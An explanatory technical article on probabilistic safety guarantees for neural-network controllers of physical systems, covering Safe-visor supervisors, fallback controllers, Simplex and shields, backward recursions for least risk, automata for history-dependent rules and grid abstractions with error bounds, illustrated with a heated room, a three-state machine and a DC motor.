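# Probabilistic safety guarantees for learned controllers with a supervisor and a fallback

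## What does a safety supervisor do, and what does its guarantee say?

A controller is a program that reads the state of a physical system, such as a room, a car or an aircraft, and chooses the system's next input. Engineers now often train a neural network for this job. The network may perform better than anything they could write by hand, but they usually cannot prove that it will never choose a dangerous input. One remedy is a safety supervisor, a second program that checks each input the network proposes and either passes it to the system or replaces it with an input from a controller that engineers trust. Random disturbances will still cause some failures, but with a good model of the system, designers can calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period and build the supervisor so that the probability stays within that limit.

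The first example in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021) is a heated room that must stay between 19 and 21 °C for six hours while it is −1 °C outside. A controller chooses a heater setting every nine minutes, for a total of 40 decisions. The unverified controller is nearly the worst possible, because it leaves the heater off throughout.

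Control engineers call the system under control the plant, and they write its behaviour as a rule for getting from one step to the next:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), noise)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the input, and the noise is a fresh random draw at every step. In the room the state is a single number, the temperature, and the rule is

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.022·(x(k) + 1) + 0.05·u(k)·(50 − x(k)) + noise

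The term with 0.022 is the heat lost to the outside, and the term with 0.05 is the heat gained from a 50 °C heater, whose setting u(k) runs from 0 to 0.6. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The run starts at 19.01 °C. With the heater off, the expected temperature nine minutes later is 18.57 °C, and the chance that the room has left the permitted band by then is about 98%.

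The unsafe set is all temperatures below 19 °C or above 21 °C. Entering it once, however briefly, counts as failure. The horizon H is the number of steps considered, here 40. The tolerance η is the largest probability of failure within the horizon that the designer will accept. Zhong and colleagues write it as ρ and set it at 1% for the room.

At each step, the unverified learned controller proposes an input. It alone is responsible for the task, and the rest of the architecture treats it as a black box, so the example can use a fixed rule where a real application would have a network. A fallback controller runs beside it. Designers compute the fallback in advance from the model of the plant, solely to minimize the probability of entering the unsafe set. The supervisor then estimates the probability of failure if the plant took the proposed input now and the fallback's inputs from then on,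 and it allows the proposed input only if that estimate is within the tolerance. In the example, the supervisor can allow nine minutes without heating at 20.8 °C, where this does no harm, but must block it at 19.01 °C.

Zhong and his co-authors call the fallback the safety advisor and the whole system the Safe-visor architecture. They also describe the architecture as a sandbox, the computer-security term for an environment where an untrusted program can run without access to the critical parts of its host.

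### The guarantee

The designer wants the complete system, with supervisor and fallback in place, to satisfy

P( x(k) is in the unsafe set for some k = 0, 1, …, H ) ≤ η

whatever the learned controller proposes. The probability here is over the noise only. Nobody assigns probabilities to the network's behaviour: the inequality has to hold for every controller that someone might plug in, including one that reacts differently to the same state at different times. The only demand on the proposals is that they lie within the range of inputs the plant accepts.

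The guarantee also depends on the starting point. If the fallback, acting alone from the first step, would fail with probability 3%, no supervisor can guarantee a failure probability of 1%. Zhong and colleagues therefore choose the horizon to suit the tolerance, lengthening H for as long as the fallback's own risk stays within the tolerance from every safe state of their model. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) advise lowering the requirement, if possible, when no action is safe enough.

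Later papers keep the form of the inequality but widen what counts as failure. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) allows rules about what must happen over time. In its running example, one car follows another, and the gap must shrink to 3 or less within eight steps, stay there for three more, and never exceed 10. *Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) adds an opponent who sees each input before choosing a harmful disturbance, and requires the guarantee to hold against every such choice. The notation also differs between these papers. In the 2023 paper, η is the required probability of safety, so a tolerance of 1% is written as η = 99%.

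With a tolerance of 1%, the inequality permits a hundred failures in ten thousand runs and doesn't identify which runs will fail. It also doesn't limit how bad a failure is, since a room at 18.9 °C and a room at 5 °C count the same. In sampled systems like this one, it covers only the moments when the controller reads the state, a restriction that *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) states explicitly for its own bounds. With nine minutes between readings, the temperature could dip below 19 °C and recover without counting as a failure.

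The guarantee ends after step H. An operator can start a new period with a new allowance, provided the room is then in a state from which the fallback can meet the tolerance, but the allowances add up. Four six-hour periods at 1% each give a bound of 4% for the day. Over a year the sum far exceeds 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the system completes its task. A supervisor that refused every proposal would satisfy the inequality, even though the learned controller would then have no effect. Könighofer and her co-authors distinguish safety from task completion by what a finite record of a run can prove. Such a record can prove that a drone has crashed, but not that it will never reach its destination. A supervisor can sometimes help indirectly, for instance by forbidding flights that would drain the battery before arrival, but the learned controller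 still has to fly the drone there.

The guarantee also depends on the model, as Könighofer and colleagues stress, so it can fail even if the proof contains no error. Suppose the night outside the heated room is −10 °C but the supervisor still calculates with −1 °C. If the room is at 19.01 °C, then even with full heating there is a nearly 7% chance that it will be below 19 °C at the next reading. That is several times the tolerance for the entire six hours.

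### Why supervise the network when one could verify it?

Neural network verification tools check properties such as whether a small change to a network's input can alter its decision. This problem is NP-complete because of the non-linear functions inside the network, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Zhong and colleagues (2023) wrote that exact tools were practical only for simple networks with a few layers of a few hundred neurons each, whereas larger designs have millions of parameters. Researchers have kept working on this, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that compares tools on scalability and speed.

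A supervisor would still be useful even if verification tools were faster. To draw a conclusion about the room, someone must combine what is proved about the network's outputs with the plant and the noise, and must start again whenever the network is retrained. Some controllers cannot be verified this way because their suppliers will not disclose how they work. Another option is to train the network to be safe by rewarding safe behaviour. A reward that captures the safety rule is hard to design for some tasks, and the related method of training under constraints ensures only that the network respects them on average, as Goodall (2026) points out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*.

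With a supervisor in place, the proof depends only on the fallback, the acceptance rule and the plant model, so it holds for any network. Goodall uses a linear fallback because engineers have workable methods for finding a region that the plant will never leave under such a controller. The fallback and the model must both be trustworthy, and for some plants, providing them will be harder than training the network was.

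### Simplex, shields and the step to noisy systems

The pattern is older than the current interest in neural networks. Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" presented the Simplex architecture. In a 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has a verified slow sorting program and an unverified fast one. The fast program may rearrange the list but not alter its items, and a quick check tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a person could take the fast program's place.

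Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's rule is to allow a command if the plant would stay in a region from which the verified controller can keep it stable. He gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the stability envelope of the secondary one. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's department, treats Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers and to update control software on running systems. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical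 engineering, reports that it has since spread to flight control and spacecraft autonomy.

Accounts differ on whether the verified controller needs the same functions as the advanced one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as fundamental to Simplex that it does not. In the longer Safe-visor paper, Zhong and colleagues interpret the original design as having two controllers that perform the same task, one better than the other, with only later variants limiting the safe controller to keeping the system safe. The Boeing example fits their reading, since either controller can fly the aircraft. Their own fallback could not run a mission, so the designer can build it for safety alone.

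Shields came from another field, digital hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Its sensors, pedestrian buttons and optimisation code may make it too complex to verify. The shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without an all-red phase between. It changes the controller's output only when that output would break a rule, and then as little as possible. An inspector can certify the shield without certifying the controller. Researchers later added shields to systems that learn by trial and error. In that field's terms, the Safe-visor supervisor is a "post-shield", which replaces bad actions after the learner has chosen them, whereas a "pre-shield"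 gives the learner a list of permitted actions beforehand.

The early shields needed a system with finitely many states. Simplex could handle continuous quantities such as temperature and speed, but its variants assumed either no disturbance or a bounded one. Neither approach covered a room with Gaussian noise. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo addressed this case in 2019, in the first version of the paper with the heated room, and knew of no earlier method for supervising unverified controllers in noisy systems. Their proof applied only to a grid of 2,000 temperature cells that approximated the room, and it did not account for the approximation error. In the longer paper, Zhong and colleagues concede that only experiments could support the earlier guarantee for the room itself, and they add a bound on the error.

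### Hard and probabilistic guarantees

The traffic-light shield guarantees that the forbidden outputs never occur. To get such a hard guarantee for a plant in an unpredictable environment, designers treat the environment as an opponent. A state counts as safe only if the controller can keep the plant out of the unsafe set whatever the opponent does. This is the right standard where any failure is intolerable, but it gives rare events as much weight as common ones.

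In the heated-room example, the expected temperature at the next step is 20.52 °C if the room is at 21 °C with the heater off, and 19.49 °C if it is at 19 °C with full heating. A controller can therefore keep the room between 19 and 21 °C forever if no disturbance exceeds about 0.48 °C, and a designer who assumed that limit could prove absolute safety. But Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C exceeds the limit in about 1.6% of steps, so the assumption fails in nearly half of all six-hour runs. Most of these large disturbances are harmless because they occur when the room is well inside the range or push it back towards the middle, and in simulation the fallback alone fails in fewer than 1% of runs. Only a calculation that weights disturbances by their probability can take this into account.

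Assuming a higher limit does not help, because Gaussian noise can exceed any limit with some probability. In the simplest example, from Cosner and colleagues, the next state equals the input plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the safe states lie between −1 and 1. Even with the best input, which is always 0, the state has a more than 30% chance of landing outside the band at each step. The chance of staying safe for ten steps is about 2%. The room is much less likely to leave its band. When the expected temperature is exactly in the middle, the chance of leaving at the next reading is about six in ten million. No controller can do better than that at any step, so none can keep the room within the band for more than about thirty years on average.

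Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) give the general result in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that, under unbounded noise, the state leaves the safe set in finite time with probability 1. The argument requires the risk at each step to stay above some fixed positive level, as it does in both of these examples. They note that unbounded noise is common in practice because the standard methods robots use to estimate their own position produce errors without a firm bound.

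A guarantee can cover a longer period when disturbances have a known bound. Goodall assumes such a bound and a region that the fallback never leaves, and can then allot smaller and smaller amounts of risk whose sum stays below the tolerance even over an infinite run. Without such assumptions, the designer has to choose a finite horizon. Könighofer and colleagues suggest matching it to the length of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time needed to carry out a safety procedure.

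## How is the chance of staying safe calculated for a system with finitely many states?

Once the horizon is fixed, a designer can calculate the smallest failure probability that any controller could achieve. The calculation works backward from the end of the horizon to the present, and it is exact if the system has finitely many states. A room has a continuous range of temperatures, so the method gives only an approximate answer for it, but a machine with three states is enough to show how the method works.

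### States, actions and probabilities

A Markov decision process is a model of a system whose next state depends partly on a controller's choice and partly on chance. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For each state x and action u, it specifies the probability P(x′ | x, u) that the next state will be x′. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything else that affects them. For example, if a gust of wind usually lasts for several steps, a drone's state must include the wind, because position and speed alone do not determine the probabilities for its next position.

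Suppose a machine has the states "middle", "edge" and "failed". From the middle, the controller can choose a gentle action, which leads to the edge with probability 0.01, or a fast one, which leads there with probability 0.1. Otherwise the machine stays in the middle. At the edge, the only action returns the machine to the middle with probability 0.9, leaves it at the edge with probability 0.05, and makes it fail with probability 0.05. No action leads out of "failed".

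The machine stays failed because entering the unsafe set once counts as failure. Zhong and colleagues' finite model of the heated room likewise merges all temperatures outside the permitted band into a single "sink" state. Without it, a run could leave the band, warm up again and count as safe at the end.

### The backward recursion

The least risk, V*(x, n), is the smallest probability of failure that any controller can achieve from state x with n steps left. With no steps left, there is nothing to decide:

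V*(x, 0) = 1 if x is unsafe, and 0 if x is safe

Now suppose that the designer has the values for n steps and wants those for n+1. Action u leads to state x′ with probability P(x′ | x, u), and from there the best possible controller fails with probability V*(x′, n). The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is the risk of taking action u now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The least risk is the lowest such average:

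V*(x, n+1) = min over u of Σ P(x′ | x, u) · V*(x′, n), for safe x

The sum runs over all next states x′ and gives the action risk, q(x, u, n+1), which a supervisor needs when a learned controller proposes u. V* remains 1 in unsafe states.

With one step left, the machine cannot fail from the middle, because it would have to pass through the edge first. From the edge, it fails with probability 0.05. With two steps left, the gentle action from the middle has a risk of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 and the fast one a risk of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the least risk from the middle is 0.0005. From the edge, the risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0525. With three steps left, the gentle action from the middle has a risk of 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.0525 = 0.00102.

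| Steps left | Risk of gentle action from middle | Risk of fast action from middle | Least risk from middle | Least risk from edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0525 |
| 3 | 0.00102 | 0.0057 | 0.00102 | 0.053075 |

The highest possible chance of staying safe for three steps from the middle is therefore 99.898%. Taking one fast action at the start, followed by gentle ones, lowers the chance to 99.43%. A controller that always chose the fast action would have a 99.025% chance.

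Working backwards takes far less computation than checking every controller. The finite model of the heated room has 2,000 temperature cells, 25 heater settings and 40 steps. A controller assigns a setting to every cell at every step, so there are 25 to the power of 80,000 possible controllers. The recursion finds the best one from two million action risks, one for each combination of cell, setting and step.

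The general technique, dynamic programming, is much older than its use for safety. Amin, Abate and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, treated safety verification as an optimal control problem. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, worked out the recursion for systems that combine continuous quantities with discrete modes. In their example, which is also about heating, a controller must keep several rooms within a temperature range but can heat only one at a time.

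Textbook dynamic programming usually adds up costs over time, which doesn't suit safety, because a run that spends ten steps in the unsafe set has failed no more than a run that spends one. Abate and colleagues replace the sum in two ways. The first gives each safe state a 1 and each unsafe state a 0 and multiplies these numbers over the run, so the product is 1 only if the whole run is safe. This leads to a recursion that maximises the probability of safety. The second gives unsafe states a 1 and safe states a 0 and takes the maximum over the run, which leads to the recursion for least risk above. They prove that the maximum probability of safety and the least risk always add up to 1, and that the same actions are optimal in both.

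The minimum in the recursion also makes the result independent of the learned controller. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) use a recursion to define the failure probability of one trained network, whose actions may fail to execute or execute twice. Their recursion needs no minimum because the network fixes the action in every state. V* depends only on the plant, the unsafe set and the horizon, so designers can calculate it before training a network.

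### The minimising actions as a fallback

While calculating V*, the designer can record which action gave the minimum in each state for each number of steps left. The resulting table is the fallback controller. At run time, a program only has to look up the action for the current state and the number of steps left. The table for the heated room has 80,000 entries.

Abate and colleagues call such a controller "maximally safe" and note that one always exists if there are finitely many inputs. With a continuous range of inputs, the risk could get arbitrarily close to a lower limit that no input reaches, so they add a condition that rules this out.

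Working backward from the end again shows why no controller can do better. With no steps left, all controllers have the same risk. If no controller can do better than V*(x′, n) with n steps left, then none can do better than V*(x, n+1) with one more step, because a controller must take some action and V*(x, n+1) is the smallest risk that any action offers. Choosing at random among several actions does not help, because the average of their risks cannot be lower than the smallest one. Remembering the past does not help either, because the past has no influence on what happens next once the state is given. The argument therefore also covers a neural network with an internal memory or a random component.

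The best action can depend on the time left. With one step to go, the gentle and fast actions are equally safe from the middle, because even if the fast one takes the machine to the edge, the period ends before it can fail there. The calculation doesn't penalize ending a period at the edge, but starting a new period from there carries a risk of at least 5% on the first step. A designer who expects consecutive periods should therefore restrict the states in which a period may end, or calculate over a longer horizon.

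### What the least risk rules out

The least risk never falls as the horizon grows, because under any controller, a run that has failed within three steps has also failed within four. When the machine starts in the middle, each extra step at first adds about 0.05 percentage points to the least risk. The fallback alone can keep the risk below 1% for 20 steps but not for 21. After about 1,330 steps, the machine is more likely to have failed than not, even if the controller makes the safest choice every time.

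The least risk from the starting state, V*(x₀, H), is also a lower limit on the tolerance, because a learned controller, a supervisor and a fallback together form a single controller, and no controller has a risk below V*(x₀, H). Starting from the middle, a supervisor could certify a tolerance of 0.1% over two steps, where the least risk is 0.05%, but no acceptance rule would let it do so over three steps, where the least risk is 0.102%. A tolerance equal to V*(x₀, H) is achievable, but the learned controller then has a choice only where several actions are tied for safest.

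For a given tolerance and horizon, Abate and colleagues define the maximal safe set as the starting states whose least risk is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1% and a horizon of 20 steps, the set for the three-state machine contains only the middle. In the model of the heated room, the set contains every safe state. The machine's edge is also a safe state, but a 1% tolerance excludes it even for a single step, because the risk from there is already 5%. A designer could still give a guarantee for runs that start in the middle, and the calculation would account for later visits to the edge.

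### Disturbances chosen by an opponent

The recursion needs a probability for every outcome, but some disturbances have no reliable probability estimates. In *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues consider a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that has to hover over a moving ground vehicle. They treat actuator noise and errors in the flight model as random, but not the vehicle's acceleration, because its driver may be trying to get away.

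They therefore use a stochastic game, which is a Markov decision process with a second player. This opponent chooses an input w that also affects the probabilities, and its aim is to make the controller fail. For a controller that only has to avoid failure, the recursion becomes:

V*(x, n+1) = min over u of max over w of Σ P(x′ | x, u, w) · V*(x′, n)

For each action, the designer finds the most harmful disturbance, then picks the action with the smallest worst-case harm. Suppose an opponent can hit the three-state machine with a gust whenever it is at the edge. The gust raises the probability of failure there from 0.05 to 0.1 and lowers the probability of returning to the middle from 0.9 to 0.85. The least risk over three steps, starting from the middle, then doubles from 0.00102 to 0.00204.

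The order of the minimum and the maximum reflects who moves first. Suppose a controller steers left or right, an opponent pushes left or right, and the system fails with probability 0.1 if they choose the same side. An opponent that sees the controller's choice can always match it, so the risk is 0.1. If the controller could see the push first, the risk would be zero. If both chose at the same time, the controller's best strategy would be to toss a coin, which would give a risk of 0.05.

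Kamgarpour and colleagues deliberately let the opponent see the controller's action. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues do the same in *Automata-based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems* (2021), and give two reasons. The guarantee then holds however the disturbance arises, even from a source that isn't hostile. The controller also never gains by choosing actions at random, so the fallback can still be a table with one action per entry.

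In the quadrotor example, the controller maximises the probability of reaching a target without leaving a safe range. Along each horizontal axis, the quadrotor has one second, divided into ten steps, to get within 0.2 metres of the vehicle's position and 0.2 metres per second of its speed. It must never exceed limits of 1.2 metres and 1 metre per second. The calculation identifies the starting positions and speeds from which the quadrotor will succeed along one axis with a probability of at least 80%, for any vehicle acceleration up to 0.4 metres per second squared along that axis.

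Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022) apply the Safe-visor architecture to this kind of game in *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*. A guarantee against every opponent makes the supervisor cautious. If the driver is not paying attention to the quadrotor, the true risk may be far below the calculated one, and the supervisor will refuse actions that it could have allowed. A hard guarantee would be even more cautious, because it would treat the random noise as an opponent too. The recursion also yields the opponent's most harmful reply in each state. *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* derives these replies together with the control policy, and engineers could use them as a severe test in simulation.

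### Rules that depend on the past

The rules discussed so far can be checked from the current state alone, but the rule for a DC motor that Zhong and colleagues use as a test case also depends on the motor's past. The current through the motor must stay between 0 and 2.4, and its speed must stay between 1.5π and 2.5π radians per second. But once the speed has entered an inner band from 1.875π to 2.125π, it must remain between 1.75π and 2.25π from then on. (The paper's text gives the top of the inner band as 2.215π, apparently a misprint, since the formal version of the rule has 2.125π.) A speed of 1.6π is therefore acceptable before the motor has reached the inner band but a violation afterwards.

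As with the lasting gust of wind, the solution is to add the missing information to the state. Here one fact about the past is enough, and a deterministic finite automaton can track it. The automaton has finitely many memory states and reads one symbol at a time. Its current memory state and the symbol determine its next memory state. A labelling function, L, turns each measurement of the motor into a symbol for the range it falls in.

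The motor's automaton needs three memory states, here called "loose", "tight" and "violated". It starts in "loose" and moves to "tight" when the speed enters the inner band. It moves from "loose" to "violated" if the speed or current leaves the wide limits, and from "tight" to "violated" if the speed leaves the narrower limits or the current leaves its range. It never leaves "violated". This is the accepting state in automata terminology, which can be confusing because the automaton accepts exactly the records that break the rule.

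The designer then runs the recursion on pairs (x, m), where x is the state of the motor and m is the memory state. V*(x, m, 0) is 1 if m is "violated" and 0 otherwise. For the other memory states,

V*(x, m, n+1) = min over u of Σ P(x′ | x, u) · V*(x′, m′, n)

where m′ is the memory state that follows m when the automaton reads L(x′). The automaton adds no randomness of its own, because x′ determines m′. The sink state of the heated room is the simplest case of such a memory, since it records only whether the system has ever failed.

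The extra memory multiplies the number of states. The finite model of the motor has 1,601 states, so with three memory states the recursion covers up to 4,803 pairs of motor state and memory state. The fallback's table needs entries for these pairs too, and the automaton has to run alongside the motor so that the fallback and supervisor use the correct limits. The automaton reads the starting state as well as the later ones. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, the motor starts at 2π, inside the inner band, so the narrower limits apply from the beginning and the automaton never switches from "loose" to "tight" during the run.

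Some rules need the opposite treatment. In the car-following example, the gap between the cars has to become small and stay small for a few steps, so the automaton has to count how many steps it has stayed small. A finite record can show that the rule has been met, so the automaton's accepting state stands for success. The designer maximises the probability of reaching that state before the horizon ends, and any run that has not reached it by then counts as a failure.

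Designers can write the rule as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and in what order. A program such as SPOT can then convert the formula into an automaton, so they do not have to draw it by hand.

In the 2021 paper on automata-based synthesis, Zhong and colleagues handle memory and an opponent together by combining the game and the automaton into a larger game, where each state pairs a game state with an automaton state. The recursion again takes a minimum over actions and a maximum over disturbances. In their running example, the system's output over 20 steps must stay between −2 and 2 if it starts between 0 and 2, and between −1.8 and 1.8 if it starts between −1.8 and 0. The automaton only has to remember which range the output started in, and the opponent may push the output towards whichever limit is easier to cross.

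## How does the calculation carry over to a continuous physical system?

The recursion for the least risk works through a list of states, but the temperature of a room can take infinitely many values. In principle the recursion still holds, with an integral over the next temperatures in place of the sum. However, *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) points out that it would then require a separate minimisation at each of uncountably many states. Designers therefore replace the plant with a finite abstraction, a model with finitely many states. They can solve that model exactly, but must work out how far its answer may be from the true least risk.

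### Cells and representative points

In their model of the heated room, Zhong and colleagues divide the temperature range into 2,000 cells, each 0.001 °C wide, and represent all the temperatures in a cell by a single point.

The transition probabilities come from the plant's equation. If the room is at 20 °C and the heater at 0.3, the expected temperature nine minutes later is 19.988 °C, and noise spreads the actual temperature around that value in a bell curve. The chance of moving to a cell is the area under the curve over that cell. For the cell from 20.000 to 20.001 °C, it is about 0.2%. The chance of ending below 19 °C or above 21 °C is assigned to the sink state. Repeating this for every starting cell and each of the 25 heater settings gives 100 million probabilities, or 0.8 GB at eight bytes each. The designer computes them once, before the system runs.

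### The error in the grid model

The proof in the first Safe-visor paper applies only to this grid model, not to the room. A room at 19.0001 °C is slightly more likely to drop below 19 °C than its representative point at 19.0005 °C, and the calculation ignores the difference. A new discrepancy arises at every step, and the proof does not bound their combined effect.

One repair is to calculate an explicit error bound and subtract it from the tolerance. If each representative point is at the centre of its cell, the true temperature is at most 0.0005 °C away. For any event, the bell curves for the two temperatures then give probabilities that differ by at most about 0.1%. Over 40 steps, these differences add up to at most 4%. This bound is valid, but it is four times the 1% tolerance. To reduce the bound to 0.1%, the designer would need cells 40 times narrower, which would make the table of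 probabilities 1,600 times larger, or about 1.3 TB.

The same paper's second example is a stretch of road where a traffic light controls one of two entrances and the traffic density must stay below 20. The calculation uses 20,000 cells and 8,186 steps. The same reasoning gives an error bound of about 69%, compared with a tolerance of 0.05%. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the error of representative-point methods generally grows in proportion to the number of steps, which makes long horizons especially difficult.

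These bounds are much too pessimistic. They assume that all the misplaced probability turns safe runs into failures, when most of it only moves the room from one safe temperature to a neighbouring one. The two other repairs described below avoid this assumption.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A designer can also build the error into the model. For each pair of cells, the designer finds the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first to the second, over all starting points in the first cell. The result is an interval Markov decision process. Its recursion assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

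V(i, n+1) = min over u of max over p of Σ p(j) · V(j, n)

Here i and j are cells, V(j, n) is the risk bound for cell j with n steps left, and p is any set of probabilities that lie within their intervals and add up to 1. In effect, an opponent picks p after seeing the controller's action, as in the games of the previous section. The computer can find the worst p quickly. It first gives every cell its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the riskiest cell until that cell reaches its upper limit, then to the next riskiest, and so on.

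Since the true probabilities always lie within the intervals, the true risk can't exceed the calculated one. Laurenti and Lahijanian also prove that the result approaches the true least risk as the cells shrink. In their example, a state moves only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps, starting between −0.25 and 0.25. In the cell between 0.9 and 1, the chance of crossing the upper limit at the next step rises from 16% at the lower end to 50% at the upper end, and the interval model may use 50% for the whole cell. With cells of width 0.1, the method certifies a safety probability of 75.6%. With cells of width 0.02, the last cell's range narrows to between 42% and 50%, and the certified probability rises to 97.5%, compared with a true probability of about 99%.

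In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) explain why intervals usually do better than a separate error bound. A separate bound is computed alongside the model and added to its final answer, whereas an interval affects the answer only where the uncertainty matters for safety. But they also show that intervals discard information. In their example, the noise has a one-in-five chance of sending the state to one of two neighbouring regions, and which one depends on the exact starting point. Both regions' intervals therefore start at zero, so the opponent may give both a probability of zero, which is impossible in the real system. They propose a model in which the two regions together always receive a probability of one-fifth and the opponent only chooses between them. They prove that this gives tighter guarantees than an interval model with the same cells.

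*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how to build the intervals from sampled runs, even for a nonlinear plant whose equation is unknown, as long as the designer knows a limit on how sharply the plant responds to small changes.

### Running the plant and the model side by side

The third repair compares individual runs. Suppose the room and its grid model start at the same temperature, with the same heater settings and the same noise at every step. A warmer room loses more heat, so any temperature difference between the two shrinks by at least 2.2% per step, while rounding to a representative point adds at most 0.0005 °C. The difference is therefore at most 0.0005/0.022, or about 0.023 °C, however long the run lasts. As long as the model stays between 19.023 and 20.977 °C, the room stays between 19 and 21 °C. The designer can run the recursion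 with the narrower band, and the resulting bound holds for the room.

In the traffic example, differences shrink by 40% per step, so a margin of 0.00125 below the limit of 20 is enough for any horizon. The grid for which the first method gave an error bound of 69% is therefore more than fine enough. The noise is unbounded in both examples, but this doesn't matter because the same noise moves the plant and the model equally.

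In their longer paper, Zhong and colleagues use a general version of this idea, the (ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic relation, which they take from a 2017 paper by Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate. The relation specifies which plant states match which model states, and it has to meet three conditions:

- When the states match, the plant's output is within ε of the model's output. The output is the part of the state that the safety rule refers to.
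- When the states match, then for every input to the model there is an input to the plant such that the next states also match with probability at least 1−δ.
- The starting states match.

The second condition makes the fallback usable on the plant. The designer computes the fallback for the model, and an "interface function" converts each model input into one for the plant, usually with a correction that pushes the plant towards the model. The room needs no correction, but a plant in which small differences grow would need one. The corrections use up part of the plant's input range. In the car-following example, the follower car accepts inputs from −8 to 8, and the designers limit the model's inputs to between −0.3 and 0.3, partly so that the converted input always stays within the car's range.

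The model also has to run during operation. At each step, a program reads the plant's new state, updates the model's state to match, and looks up the fallback's input for the model. In the version for games, Zhong and colleagues require the two states to keep matching no matter which disturbance the opponent chooses, so the model also needs a disturbance that matches the opponent's.

### The corrected recursion

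The two parameters enter the calculation separately. The plant's state may be up to ε away from the model's, so the designer enlarges the unsafe set by ε on every side and counts the model as failed when it enters the enlarged set. As long as the two states stay within ε of each other, the plant is safe whenever the model is.

To account for δ, suppose that the model is in state x̂ and takes action u. It moves to x̂′ with probability P(x̂′ | x̂, u). With probability at least 1−δ, the plant's new state matches x̂′, and the risk from there is at most V(x̂′, n). Otherwise the model is no longer informative about the plant, and the designer assumes the worst, a risk of 1. Since V is never more than 1, the total is highest when the match fails with probability exactly δ. This gives

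V(x̂, n+1) = min over u of [ (1−δ) · Σ P(x̂′ | x̂, u) · V(x̂′, n) + δ ]

with V equal to 1 in the enlarged unsafe set. The argument requires the chance of losing the match to be at most δ whichever state the model moves to. Zhong and colleagues state this as an assumption and note that the existing methods for constructing such relations all ensure it. With δ = 0 and ε = 0, the formula is the ordinary recursion.

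Rules with a memory need one more adjustment. When the speed in the DC motor's model is just outside the inner band, the motor's actual speed may already be inside it, where the narrower limits apply. The recursion therefore considers every output within ε of the model's and uses the memory state with the highest risk. For the two cars, where the designer maximises the probability of success, the sum has the same factor 1−δ but no added δ, because a run that stops matching the model counts as a failure.

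### Why long horizons need δ near zero

If the model itself never fails, the formula gives a risk bound of δ after one step, (1−δ)δ + δ after two, and 1 − (1−δ)ⁿ after n. With δ = 0.01, the bound is at least 7.7% after eight steps. After 600 steps it is at least 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 99.8%, which is too high to be useful. The motor's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so 600 steps take only twelve seconds.

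Zhong and colleagues require the motor to follow its rule for seven minutes, or 21,000 steps, with a tolerance of 0.1%. Even if the model never failed, this would limit δ to about one in 21 million. They set δ to exactly zero, which they can do because the same noise drives the motor and its model, as in the room. All the inaccuracy then goes into ε, which doesn't build up from step to step.

The value of ε depends on the grid. The table shows how much of the motor's narrower speed band, originally 1.57 radians per second wide, remains after the designer removes ε from each end. It also gives the supervisor's average time per decision.

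| Grid for speed and current | States | ε | Speed band left (rad/s) | Supervisor's time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 101 | 0.5021 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 20 × 20 | 401 | 0.2297 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,601 | 0.1138 | 1.34 | 0.38 |
| 60 × 60 | 3,601 | 0.0759 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

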